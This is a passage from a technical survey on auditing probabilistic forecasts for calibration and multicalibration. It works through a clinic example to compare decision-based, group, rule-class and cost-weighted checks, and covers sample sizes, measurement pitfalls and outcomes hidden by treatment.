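3. Not treating looked at least as good in each of these cases, so on average it really was.

The doctor's average loss per treated patient is at most the remaining bias in the forecasts that lead her to treat. She gains p − 0.4 by treating a patient with risk p. If the forecasts of 40% or more run 3 points too high on average, the patients she treats have an average risk of at least 37%, so she loses at most 0.03 per patient on average compared with leaving them all untreated.

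Choosing events by action reduces their number more when the advisor forecasts several outcomes at once. For a set of skin conditions, the number of cases needed to calibrate every combination of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of conditions, while three possible actions make only three events. Zhao and colleagues tested calibration by action on images of skin lesions in seven categories, with a network that was about 90% accurate. A hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment would have suffered much larger losses than it expected from the forecasts. After the researchers recalibrated the forecasts by action, expected and actual losses almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated sets of losses with three actions, the decisions improved only slightly. The hospital would mainly have gained a more accurate estimate of its losses, and results from random losses are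 weak evidence of how much a real clinic would gain.

Some decisions have too many possible actions to list. For example, a doctor who can freely combine ten drugs has 1,024 possible treatment plans. Suppose the advisor forecasts each drug's benefit and the benefits add up. Noarov and colleagues show that the check then needs only ten events of the form "the recommended plan includes this drug", plus one event that covers all cases. If the forecasts are unbiased on these eleven events, no single fixed plan would have done better than the recommended plans.

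These guarantees hold only for the utilities that defined the events. Suppose the advisor says 0% for young men, 20% for older women and 50% for everyone else. Below 40%, the forecasts and the outcomes both average 10%, so both decision events pass. Then a milder drug lowers the treatment threshold to 15%. The doctor now treats the 1,000 older women, whose true risk is 10%, and loses 0.05 on each of them.

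An auditor who doesn't know the future thresholds can check intervals of forecasts instead, such as "between 15% and 25%". Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that a modest number of records is enough to check all intervals together. The auditor multiplies each interval's bias by its share of the cases and takes the largest result. The doctor can't gain more than about twice that figure by readjusting the forecasts while keeping their order, whatever losses she assigns to the possible outcomes. The older women make up a quarter of the patients and have a bias of 10 points, which gives 0.025 and a limit of 0.05 per patient. The doctor's loss with the milder drug is 0.0125, which is within that limit.

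Checking intervals is enough when the forecast is a single probability, because its possible values lie on a line. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that with many possible outcomes, covering every conceivable utility is computationally infeasible in general, even for two actions, although the number of cases needed stays manageable. Naming a few realistic utilities to check avoids this problem.

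Checking by action or by interval doesn't expose the advisor that says 30% to everyone, because all 4,000 patients fall into one event. The definition of Zhao and colleagues covers only decision rules that depend on the forecast alone. Noarov and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups, which the auditor has to choose, by checking each action within each group. Ten groups and two actions make 20 events, compared with 100 if the auditor sorts each group's forecasts into ten bins instead.

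### Named groups and their intersections

With k yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can check each attribute separately, each combination of two, and so on up to the 2^k cells that specify all k attributes. The last column assumes that every attribute splits the patients evenly.

| Groups defined by | Number of groups | With 10 attributes | With 20 attributes | Average size among 4,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
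| One attribute | 2k | 20 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Two attributes | 2k(k − 1) | 180 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Three attributes | 4k(k − 1)(k − 2)/3 | 960 | 9,120 | 500 |
| All k attributes | 2^k | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 4 (10 attributes), under 1 (20) |

A little algebra shows what each row misses. Code each attribute as +1 or −1, and suppose all the complete cells are the same size. The bias in a cell is then

bias = c₀ + Σ cᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

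with one term for every possible product of attributes. If the single-attribute groups all pass, c₀ and every cᵢ are zero, but the products of two or more attributes remain free. For the 4,000 patients, with young and male coded as +1, the bias is exactly 20·x₁x₂ points. Checking pairs forces the two-attribute terms to zero, so it would expose this bias.

Checking pairs of attributes can still miss a bias that depends on the product of three. If smoking is added to age and sex, and the bias is 20·x₁x₂x₃ points, young women who smoke and young women who don't have errors of 20 points in opposite directions. The same is true for every other combination of age and sex. All the two-attribute groups pass. With ten attributes, checking pairs fixes 56 of the 1,024 terms.

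That count understates how well checking pairs usually works, because accidental errors rarely cancel out in every pair. If an advisor's estimates are 20 points too low only for young women who smoke, and half of young women smoke, the check on young women shows an error of 10 points.

Demanding calibration on many groups is reasonable as long as the groups are large. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any collection of large groups, some predictor is calibrated on all of them to within the tolerance, and that this predictor need be only slightly more complex than the rules defining the groups. An advisor that fails therefore can't be excused by saying that no predictor could have passed.

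Named groups also miss subpopulations that no attribute records. A clinic might treat two forms of a disease with overlapping lab values and have no record of which patients have which form. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, define groups by the clusters that patients' features form. They assign each patient either to the most likely cluster or to every cluster in proportion to the probability of belonging to it. Their algorithm keeps forecasts calibrated for every plausible clustering at once, which works even when the clusters overlap too much to tell apart. It wouldn't help with the 4,000 patients, because age and sex are unrelated there, so young women don't form a cluster.

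### A class of rules

An auditor can specify a class of rules instead of listing groups, and require zero bias for every rule in the class. One such class is all decision trees that use at most two yes-or-no questions per patient. These trees cover every pair of attributes and can use any cutoff, as in "over 63 with a temperature above 38.5", so the auditor doesn't have to divide age or temperature into categories beforehand.

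Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, explain what passing such a check means. They imagine a medical board that receives patients' files with outcomes. Either the outcomes really happened, or someone drew them at random using the advisor's probabilities. Outcome indistinguishability holds for a class of tests if every test in the class satisfies

|P(test accepts a real file) − P(test accepts a simulated file)| ≤ ε.

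In words, none of the tests can distinguish the advisor's simulated world from the real one. The test "a woman who had the outcome" accepts 15% of the files in both worlds, so it can't distinguish them, but "a young woman who had the outcome" accepts 12.5% of the real files and 7.5% of the simulated ones. For any group, the gap between the two percentages is the group's share of patients times the size of the advisor's bias for that group.

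Dwork and colleagues show that outcome indistinguishability is essentially multiaccuracy when the tests have access only to files, and essentially multicalibration when they also have access to the forecasts. The class of tests corresponds to the list of groups.

Two classes that sound alike can detect different biases. For example, linear rules in age and sex give each patient a score a + b·x₁ + c·x₂. If the auditor uses the score as a weight, the weighted average error is zero for every choice of a, b and c, because 20·x₁x₂ averages to zero when multiplied by each term. If the auditor instead selects patients whose score exceeds a cutoff, some coefficients select only young women, and the auditor finds the 20-point bias.

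A check on a class also matters for decisions. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced omniprediction, which Gopalan and Hu describe as a guarantee for many users at once. Each user has a different loss function, but all of them can use the same forecasts to do as well as the best rule for their loss in a benchmark class. Multicalibration on the benchmark class is enough to guarantee this for a large family of losses.

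In the example of the 4,000 patients, the guarantee depends on which rules the benchmark class includes. Rules that use one attribute, such as "treat women" or "treat the young", lose the doctor 200. Forecasting 30% for everyone earns her 0, so it is at least as good as any of them. The rule "treat young women and older men" uses two attributes and gains her 200. If the benchmark class includes that rule, the advisor's forecasts do worse than the best rule and also fail multicalibration on that class.

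According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), the original theorem required full multicalibration and covered only losses that are convex in the action and meet some further conditions. A later version requires only calibration and multiaccuracy, and the losses need not be convex. However, *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) shows that a richer family of losses requires multiaccuracy on a richer class.

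Finite records can't support the largest class an auditor might want, which is every possible subset of patients. One of these subsets is the patients who went on to have the outcome, and even an honest advisor fails on it. Allowing only rules based on the file doesn't exclude this subset if every patient's file is unique, for example because it lists an exact age and a dozen lab values.

Gopalan and colleagues report the same difficulty for checks that weight cases by a function of the forecast. Auditing is practical to the extent that a machine could learn the weighting functions from data. If the check allows every bounded function, no finite number of cases is enough. A narrower class can also be too large. They prove that no finite sample can show how much a doctor would gain from the best smooth readjustment of the forecasts, though a finite sample can show the gain from the best order-preserving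 readjustment.

Even with unlimited data, limited computation would still be a problem. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient procedure can tell which half a person belongs to. An advisor that gives everyone a 50% chance is off by 50 percentage points for each person, yet it passes every efficient test.

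The medical board can run stronger tests if it can ask the advisor for forecasts on patients of its own choosing, including invented ones, than if it has only past files. Dwork and colleagues see this as a reason to give auditors such access. They also prove, under common assumptions in complexity theory, that for some populations no efficient predictor can pass all the simple tests of this kind. Before adding such tests, an auditor should check that some feasible advisor could pass them.

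Within these limits, a stronger guarantee requires a larger class of events. If the advisor has zero bias on every listed event, it also has zero bias on every set that the auditor can build by adding and subtracting listed events. For example, subtracting young women from the young gives young men. For any other set of patients, some pattern of errors passes every check on the list but leaves that set biased, provided the forecasts aren't already at 0% or 100%. Collecting more records or tightening the tolerance only makes the results on the listed events more precise. The only alternative to a larger class is an outside assumption about the population.

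### What the doctor knows

Groups and rules come from the patient's file, but a doctor often knows things that aren't in the file. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use this knowledge to separate cases that look the same to an algorithm. If the human's judgments track the outcomes among such cases, they contain information that the algorithm lacks. In their experiments, algorithms often beat humans on average, but human judgment still improved predictions on particular cases, which could be identified beforehand.

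The doctor builds events from this idea by writing down her own forecast before she sees the advisor's. Suppose, as before, that she knows young women have a 50% risk but knows only that the average risk for everyone else is 23%.

| Event | Patients | Advisor's forecast | True rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrote 50% | 1,000 | 30% | 50% | −20 points |
| Doctor wrote 23% | 3,000 | 30% | 23% | +7 points |

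Only two events are necessary, and neither mentions age or sex. The doctor could equally have recognized high-risk patients by the way they winced.

The most useful events for deciding whether to defer are the two kinds of disagreement: the doctor would treat and the advisor recommends against it, or the reverse. If the true rate in the first kind is r, following the advisor raises her expected loss by r − 0.4 per patient. For the young women, that is 0.1 each. If r is below 0.4, she does better by following the advisor. Conversation decision calibration checks similar pairs of actions, but here the doctor's action has to be the one she chose on her own.

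Since treatment hides what would have happened without it, checking either kind of disagreement takes some untreated patients or comparable records from elsewhere.

A failure on these events doesn't show where the doctor's advantage comes from. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) examines whether an expert's prediction carries a signal that no model in a given class can extract from the recorded data, and stresses that what we can conclude about human expertise depends on the class chosen. If the class contains only linear rules in age and sex, the doctor's 50% for young women counts as such a signal, although both attributes are in the file, and a better model could learn what the doctor knows. If the class contains every rule based on the file, the signal must come from information missing from the file, so someone would have to record more about the patients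 before a model could use it.

These events also miss whatever the doctor doesn't know. In the example, she doesn't know that older men have a 50% risk. The event that includes them also includes young men and older women, and its 7-point bias has the opposite sign from the bias for older men alone. A doctor who knew only the overall average would write 30% for everyone, so her forecasts would define a single event with no bias.

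### What an error would cost

A bias on a small group can do more harm than the same bias on a large one. If an error does fifty times the usual harm to each of 40 patients, a bias on that group does as much total harm as the same bias on 2,000 ordinary patients. Checking groups in order of size alone would leave those 40 until last.

Listing high-stakes groups by name is the simplest remedy. An auditor can also give each patient a weight that reflects the cost of an error, and compare the weighted average forecast with the weighted average outcome. Suppose the adverse outcome is five times as harmful for young women as for anyone else. The weighted average forecast for the 4,000 patients is still 30%, but the weighted average outcome is

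(10% + 5·50% + 50% + 10%) / 8 = 40%.

The weighted average alone is enough to detect the bias here. If the outcome were instead five times as harmful for all young patients, the weighted average outcome would be 30%, and the advisor would pass the check. Weighting by harm reveals the bias only if the harm depends on the combination of age and sex, as the risk does.

The decision also depends on how bad the outcome would be for each patient, since a worse outcome justifies treatment at a lower risk. Zhao and colleagues' definition doesn't allow for this, because it uses the same loss function for every patient. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* extends omniprediction to losses that depend on the person. An auditor can do something similar by using each patient's own threshold to decide which action the forecast recommends.

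Irreversible errors also need attention because a check may reveal them too late. If a drug turns out to be useless for some group, the clinic can stop prescribing it once the check fails, but that doesn't help patients who have already lost an organ. The auditor should test such events on past records before anyone relies on the advisor. The test should look for probabilities that are too high as well as too low, because an unnecessary operation can do permanent harm, just as missing a necessary one can.

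### The five principles on the 4,000 patients

All the checks below concern the advisor that says 30% to everyone.

| Source of the events | Events | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Treat, don't treat | Pass |
| Decision, any threshold | All intervals of forecasts | Pass |
| Groups, one attribute | Men, women, young, older | Pass |
| Groups, two attributes | The four cells | Fail, 20 points in each |
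| Rules, linear weights | Any weighted score of age and sex | Pass |
| Rules, trees with two questions | Includes the four cells | Fail, 20 points in each |
| Doctor knows about young women | Doctor wrote 50%, doctor wrote 23% | Fail, 20 points too low and 7 too high |
| Doctor knows only the average | Doctor wrote 30% | Pass |
| Costs higher for young women | Cost-weighted average | Fail, 10 points too low |
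| Costs higher for the young | Cost-weighted average | Pass |

Only the pairs and the trees expose the bias without relying on luck. The advisor's other failures occur only because the doctor's knowledge or the costs happen to single out a cell. This example contains only one kind of error, so it doesn't show that an auditor should start with pairs. An advisor that overstated every risk by 10 points would fail nearly every check in the table, and the least demanding check would find the error soonest.

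### An order for a limited budget

The number of events matters less than their size. A longer list reduces the accuracy of Noarov and colleagues' algorithm only slightly, as with the online algorithms in the previous section, but the bias on an event shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases in it. An auditor's sampling error shrinks at about the same rate. A long list of large events is therefore more practical than a short list of tiny ones. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, find a similar trade-off when they build multicalibrated predictors, where a richer class of rules gives a stronger guarantee but needs more data.

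For a clinic with ten yes-or-no attributes, two actions and a doctor who records her own forecasts, a reasonable order is the following.

1. **Decisions and disagreements.** Sort the cases by what the doctor would have done alone and what the advisor recommended. This makes four events, and merging them in pairs gives the two events of decision calibration. They come first because they measure directly whether following the advice pays, and because a failure on the merged events already means that the doctor can't take the recommendations at face value.
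2. **High stakes.** Add the few groups for which an error is very costly or permanent, and check each action within them. This is only a handful of events, and postponing them could do harm that a later check can't undo.
3. **Single attributes, then pairs.** Check each action within each group, which takes 40 events for single attributes and 360 for pairs. Sorting the forecasts into ten bins instead would take 1,800 for the pairs alone. If every pair passes exactly, the single attributes must pass too, but they are worth checking first because the groups are twice as large and show a given bias more clearly.
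4. **A wider class of rules.** Use whatever records remain for trees with three questions, or for cutoffs on age and lab values. These rules reach subsets that nobody thought to name, but their groups are smaller and there are far more of them, so they need the most data for each bias they find.

The order depends on the advisor and its users. If the advisor has a motive to steer decisions and knows the list, the auditor should check pairs before single attributes, because an advisor can pass the single-attribute checks without compromising its aims. The auditor should also leave some combinations of the advisor's own inputs off the published list. If many doctors with different thresholds use the same forecasts, the auditor should use intervals instead of actions in every step. If the doctor has no independent view of the patients, the disagreement events add nothing, and the records are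 better used to check pairs.

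## How many cases a check needs

An auditor can miss a large bias even in an event that is on the list. The tolerance may be too loose for an event of that size, or the event may contain too few cases for the auditor to tell a bias from chance.

### Two ways to state the tolerance

A tolerance can limit the bias within an event, or it can limit that bias multiplied by the event's share of all cases:

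|bias(A)| ≤ b, or P(A)·|bias(A)| ≤ α.

Kim and colleagues use the second form, which allows a bias of up to α/P(A), so it is loose on rare events. With α = 0.01, forecasts can be off by 50 points on an event that covers 2% of cases. Among the 4,000 patients, that is 80 people, who could all get a forecast of 40% when their true risk is 90%. If an event covers less than 1% of cases, forecasts can never fail the check on it.

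Multiplying an error by the share of patients it affects makes sense for adding up errors, since an error of 50 points on 2% of patients moves the overall average as much as 1 point on everyone, but the forecasts for those 2% are still off by 50 points. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures error this way, adding up the absolute values of the weighted errors over all forecast values within a group. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, instead limit the unweighted bias within each group and range of forecasts, but they have to exempt rare cases. Their definition ignores any group that makes up less than a share γ of the population, and any range of forecasts that covers less than a share ψ of its group.

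An auditor who wants to limit bias to 5 points on every event that covers at least 2% of cases could set b = 0.05 or α = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Setting b is better, because this α would also limit bias to 0.2 points on an event that covers half the cases, which takes far more data than the decision is likely to need.

### From tolerance to sample size

Suppose an event contains n independent cases. Once the forecast for a case is fixed, its error p − y can take only two values, which are 1 apart. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, then limits the chance that the measured bias differs from the true bias by b or more:

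P(off by at least b) ≤ 2·exp(−2nb²).

With M events, the chance that at least one measurement is off by that much is no more than the sum of the M separate chances. This is the union bound, and it holds even when the events overlap. Setting the sum, 2M·exp(−2nb²), equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2M/δ) / (2b²) cases in each event.

For 200 events, a 5% risk of any error and a margin of 5 points, each event needs n = ln(8,000)/0.005, or about 1,800 cases. If the rarest event covers 2% of cases, the clinic needs about 90,000 cases in all. For a single event the figures are about 740 and 37,000, so checking 200 events takes only 2.4 times as much data as checking one. Rarity has a much larger effect, multiplying the total by 50 here.

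If the clinic can look up old records by age, sex or diagnosis, it needs only 1,800 records from the rare group instead of 90,000 from everyone. It must not select those records by outcome.

With a fixed number of records, the same formula gives the margin of error. These are the margins for the 4,000 patients, with δ at 5%:

| Patients in the event | Share of all patients | 1 event | 200 events | 10,000 events |
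|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | 3 points | 5 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 25% | 4 points | 7 points | 8 points |
| 500 | 12.5% | 6 points | 9 points | 11 points |
| 80 | 2% | 15 points | 24 points | 28 points |
| 4 | 0.1% | 68 points | over 100 | over 100 |

The advisor that says 30% to everyone is off by 20 points for young women. An auditor checking 200 events would easily find this error in data on 1,000 young women. With data on only 80, the auditor would flag the event if the measured bias exceeded 24 points, so a true bias of 20 points would usually go undetected.

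With 1,800 cases per event, the audit can still miss a bias of 5 points. An auditor who flags events with a measured bias above 5 points can be confident that those events are biased, but a true bias of 9 points can measure below 5 by chance. The audit reliably catches only biases of 10 points or more, at the same 5% risk. Catching a 5-point bias reliably requires a margin of error of 2.5 points, which takes four times as many cases, about 7,200 per event.

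Hoeffding's inequality holds for any outcome rate, so it overstates the number of cases needed when outcomes are rare. A margin of 5 points is useless for forecasts of 2%, because it would accept a true rate of 0% or 7%. For a margin of 1 point, the inequality gives 45,000 cases per event. The usual normal approximation gives roughly 2,600, because it accounts for the low variance of rare outcomes.

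The formula also assumes that nobody used the audit records to choose the advisor. If a developer picked the best of 2,400 models on those records, the union bound has to cover every pair of model and event, and the requirement rises from 1,800 to about 3,400 cases per event. Shabat and colleagues prove more generally that, for a finite set of candidate predictors, the number of cases needed grows as 1/(b²γψ) times a logarithm that includes the number of candidates. If a group is 20% of the population (γ) and a range of forecasts covers 10% of that group (ψ), the event has a probability of 2%, which gives the same factor of 50. They also prove that the dependence on b, γ and ψ can't be improved.

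Retesting a corrected advisor on the same records raises a similar problem, because the correction may simply have fitted the advisor to those records. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) uses a separate part of the data for each check, and also uses Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound to calculate how many cases each check needs. An auditor who tests repeatedly as outcomes come in, and stops on finding miscalibration, needs a different kind of test.

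### Cases that share their luck

Independence often fails in practice. One patient may appear in the records five times. Patients on one ward share the same nurses and the same outbreak. If each cluster has m cases whose errors have correlation ρ, then n cases carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 18 wards of 100 patients and a correlation of just 0.05, the required 1,800 cases are worth about 300.

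In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined an audit that tests the average error in sets of similar cases. They simulated 450 data sets with no miscalibration, each with 50,000 cases from 150 units such as hospitals. The audit should have raised a false alarm in at most 5% of the data sets, but it raised one in 9.1%, even though its intervals already allowed for correlation within units. When the same audit compared two demographic groups within a set of similar cases, the rate was only 1.3%. Modenesi and colleagues think this is because a bad month at one hospital affects both groups and cancels out in the comparison, which seems right. They estimate that the audit of average errors needs a significance level about five times stricter, though new simulations have not yet confirmed this.

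They also refuse to test a set that depends on too few hospitals. If n_h patients come from hospital h, the effective number of hospitals is (Σn_h)²/Σn_h². For example, if one hospital supplies 1,000 patients and nine others supply 100 each, the effective number is 3.3. Each tested set needs at least 15 hospitals, an effective number of at least 10, and no hospital with more than a fifth of the cases. It also needs at least 100 cases, with at least 10 outcomes and 10 non-outcomes expected from the forecasts. They report sets that fall short as untested, which is more useful to the reader than a pass.

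These sizes are the minimum for a sensible test, but they don't make it precise. By Hoeffding's formula, an event with 100 cases in an audit of 200 events has a margin of error of 21 percentage points.

### Building a multicalibrated advisor, and auditing one

A developer needs more data to build an advisor that passes than an auditor needs to measure existing forecasts, and theorists settled most of the rates only in 2026. In the table, ε is the undivided error, summed over forecast values, and |G| is the number of groups. The table omits constants and all logarithms except those in |G|. The last column gives the effect on the second term, which dominates unless the list of groups is enormous.

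| What the advisor must achieve | Cases needed | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | 1/ε² | × 4 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, randomized forecasts | ln\|G\|/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) | × 5.7 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, fixed forecasts | ln\|G\|/ε² + (ln\|G\|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | × 6.3 |
| Multicalibration | ln\|G\|/ε² + 1/ε³ | × 8 |

Calibration alone takes few cases because a developer can estimate the average outcome and forecast it for everyone. Multicalibration can rule out this shortcut. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs a population with about 1/ε risk levels and a small family of groups that together force the advisor to get nearly every level right. Each level takes about 1/ε² cases to estimate, so the total is about 1/ε³. At ε = 0.05, that is about 20 levels with 400 cases each, or 8,000 cases.

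This is a worst case, and it arises only when the list of groups grows as ε shrinks. With a fixed list, the number of cases needed still grows as 1/ε², because the groups divide the population into a fixed number of cells and the developer can forecast each cell's average. Men, women, the young and the old form only four cells. Ten overlapping groups can form 1,024, so the constant multiplying 1/ε² may be large.

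The best early methods for multicalibration drew forecasts at random, so the same patient could get different numbers on different days. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) reaches the 1/ε³ rate with fixed forecasts. For the weaker combination of calibration and multiaccuracy, *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu and colleagues) shows that randomizing does reduce the amount of data needed (second and third rows of the table).

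Some advisors forecast more than a single probability, for example a patient's expected length of stay and how variable it is. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that reaching an error of ε on k linked quantities takes about 1/ε^(k+2) cases when k is at least 2. For a mean and a measure of spread around it, k is 2, so halving the error takes 16 times as many cases.

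Many classes of groups, such as all small decision trees, are too large to list. A developer can search such a class only through a learning routine that returns the group that best matches a set of weighted cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives a method that uses such a routine and needs about d/ε³ cases, where d (the VC dimension) measures how rich the class is. Going through the class one group at a time would need fewer cases, about 1/ε³ + d/ε², but an impossible amount of computing.

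Okoroafor's more surprising result is that, for some classes, building a multicalibrated advisor is computationally easier than measuring the multicalibration error of an advisor that somebody else built. The measure adds up a single group's absolute biases over the advisor's m forecast values. To find the worst group, an auditor has to consider, for each forecast value, whether the group's forecasts run too high or too low. That makes 2^m combinations, which is a manageable 2,048 for 11 forecast values but more than 10^30 for 101. Okoroafor proves that even a good approximation is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method exists unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is wrong. Checking fewer than 4m well-chosen combinations gives an answer that may be off by a factor of √m. A developer can compensate for that factor by aiming for a smaller error and using more data, but an auditor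 can't because they have to measure the advisor as it is.

The obstacle disappears if each forecast value may have its own worst group. Okoroafor calls the resulting sum the swap error, and an auditor can estimate it with two searches per forecast value, though doing so takes more records. Two searches per value can also find the largest bias on any single combination of group and forecast value, when each combination's bias is weighted by its share of cases. The hardness result doesn't matter for a written list of a few hundred events, because the auditor can compute every one.

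### Faults in the measurement

Summing absolute biases also gives a perfect advisor a positive error score, because chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling as they would in an average. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) tested this on simulated data with known true probabilities. Those probabilities have a real multicalibration error of zero, but their estimated error was positive at every sample size tried.

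The effect is largest in small groups. Suppose an advisor states every patient's exact risk, all the risks lie between 25% and 35%, and an auditor sorts the forecasts into ten bins of equal size. The expected calibration error should be zero. On average the auditor will measure:

| Patients in the group | Patients per bin | Measured error of a perfect advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 400 | 1.8 points |
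| 1,000 | 100 | 3.7 points |
| 80 | 8 | 13 points |

A table of calibration error by subgroup will therefore tend to show the highest error for the smallest group, even if the advisor is no worse calibrated for that group. An auditor can correct for this by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the advisor's own forecasts and computing the same score on each simulated set. The real score is evidence of miscalibration only if it is well above the simulated scores.

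Results from very small cells can also look more certain than they are. If 20 patients each have a forecast of 10% and none has the outcome, the measured bias is 10 points, and the usual estimate of its sampling error is close to zero because all the outcomes are the same. Yet correct forecasts would produce this result 12% of the time. Modenesi and colleagues avoid this problem by never letting the estimate fall below the sampling error that the forecasts imply, which is 6.7 points here.

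Binning can hide bias as well as make it appear where there is none. Suppose half the cases in a 30–40% bin have a forecast of 31% and a true rate of 36%, and the other half have a forecast of 39% and a true rate of 34%. The average forecast and the average true rate are then both 35%, so the bin looks calibrated. Narrower bins would separate the two halves but add noise, so an auditor should choose the bins before seeing the outcomes.

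Some faults are software errors. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) audited programs that estimate the probability that an image of a face is fake. It used a common measure of calibration error that sorts cases by forecast and divides them into bins with equal numbers of cases. When many images had the same forecast, they stayed in the order of the original file, which listed real and fake images in separate blocks, so most bins contained only one kind. In one data set, every image had a forecast of 83.8% and 83.0% of the images were fake, so the calibration error should have been 0.008, but the calculation gave 0.268.

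The advisor that says 30% to all 4,000 patients would fare even worse. If the clinic's file listed the 1,200 patients with the outcome first, splitting it into ten bins of 400 would give three bins with an outcome rate of 100% and seven with a rate of 0%. The measured error would be 42 points, even though the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Biswas breaks ties at random. Putting all tied cases in one bin is better, because random bins of 400 would still show an error of nearly 2 points.

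An earlier version of his paper reported significant calibration gaps by gender, age and skin appearance. Those gaps disappeared with the corrected measure, and every confidence interval now includes zero. More images would not have removed the gaps, since they came from the estimator. But the corrected result doesn't show that the detector treats the groups equally, because the audit's thousands of video frames came from only 70 people and the interval for the worst age group still extends to 6 points. The evidence is one preprint by one author, though anyone can repeat the arithmetic that shows the fault. His safeguard, which is easy to copy, is to run the software on a constant forecast with the rows sorted by outcome and check that the error equals the gap between the forecast and the outcome rate.

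### Outcomes that the decision hides

All these calculations need outcomes, but we can observe each patient's outcome only with treatment or without it, not both.

A check that uses only the outcomes of untreated patients can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a forecast of 50% for some outcome if untreated, and the forecast is exactly right. The doctor treats 700 of them and leaves 300 untreated because they look well. If 60 of the 300 have the outcome, the recorded rate is 20%, and the forecast appears to be 30 points too high. Based on these records alone, the rate if all 1,000 had gone untreated could be anything from 6% to 76%, depending on how many of the other 700 would have had the outcome.

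A randomized trial of the other action can supply the missing outcomes. The clinic could use a lottery to leave untreated one in ten of the patients with forecasts of 40% or more. Those patients are a representative sample of that group, so the clinic can compare their average outcome with their average forecast. If the chance of selection differs between patients, each untreated patient must be weighted by the inverse of that chance, so that a patient with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten patients and one with a one-in-two chance counts as two.

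This is slow, because the clinic needs 18,000 patients with high forecasts to collect 1,800 untreated cases at one in ten. Under the earlier utilities, treating a patient with risk p gains p − 0.4, so leaving a patient with a 50% risk untreated loses 0.1. The total loss would be 180, nearly as much as the doctor gains by treating all 2,000 high-risk patients in the example. A lottery limited to patients near the threshold loses almost nothing, because treating and not treating are about equally good there, but it tests only the forecasts near the threshold.

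If the advisor forecasts how patients will respond to treatment, the lottery must also assign treatment to some patients who would otherwise go without it. Even then, it can only recover averages, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. If treatment lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 50% to 30%, it may have saved 20% of the patients and harmed none, or saved 50% and harmed 30%.

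Incomplete records are a different and easier problem. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to estimate bias from weak labels, meaning partial information about outcomes. In one version the auditor has a random sample of patients who had the outcome, a random sample of all patients without outcomes, and the overall outcome rate π. For an event A,

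P(A)·bias(A) = E[1(A)p] − π·P(A | outcome happened).

Young women are 25% of the 4,000 patients and their forecast is 30%, so the first term is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. They are 500 of the 1,200 patients with the outcome and π is 30%, so the second term is (500/1,200) × 0.30 = 0.125. The difference is −0.05, and dividing it by young women's 0.25 share of patients gives the same −20 points as before. The calculation needs no records of patients who stayed well.

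The answer is only as accurate as π. If the auditor believed that the overall rate was 20%, the same data would give a bias of about −3 points, and young women would pass most checks. Another version uses no individual outcomes, only files from two clinics with known and different outcome rates. It requires that the patients with the outcome be alike at both clinics, and that the patients without it be alike too. The estimate involves dividing by the difference between the two rates, so clinics at 29% and 31% give results about ten times as noisy as clinics at 20% and 40%.

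Weak labels can't replace the lottery, because the first version needs a random sample of everyone who would have had the outcome without treatment. If the doctor treats the patients at highest risk, the recorded outcomes come mostly from patients at lower risk, so they aren't a random sample.

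## Searching the data for biased subsets nobody listed

A written list contains only the subsets that somebody thought of. An auditor can search the records for others by fitting a model to the advisor's errors and picking out the patients with large predicted errors. This can turn up combinations of traits that no one would have listed. But the auditor then has to separate real bias from chance patterns, and a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out bias in the kinds of subset it couldn't detect.

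### Search one sample, test another

The search tries to predict the residual, r = p − y, which is the forecast minus the outcome in one case. If the advisor's forecasts equal the true risks given the patient's file, the residual averages zero in every subset that the file can define, so nothing in the file predicts it. The search has four steps.

1. Split the records at random into a discovery sample and a test sample.
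2. On the discovery sample, fit a model g(x) that predicts the residual from the patient's features.
3. Freeze the model. Either pick out the patients with a large predicted residual, or keep g(x) as a weight for every patient.
4. On the test sample, compute the bias in the chosen subset, or the average of g(x)·r. Both should be close to zero if the forecasts are right.

The fresh sample is essential. Suppose an advisor says 30% for 4,000 patients who each have a 30% risk, and ten irrelevant yes-or-no attributes divide them into 1,024 cells of about four. In about eight cells, all four patients have the outcome by chance, so the advisor seems 70 points too low there. New patients in those cells would still have the outcome 30% of the time.

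*Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) does the second step with boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. The amount of data used for boosting matters when the forecasts are wrong, because a poorly fitted g(x) may miss the bias, but it doesn't affect the test's behavior in large samples when the forecasts are right.

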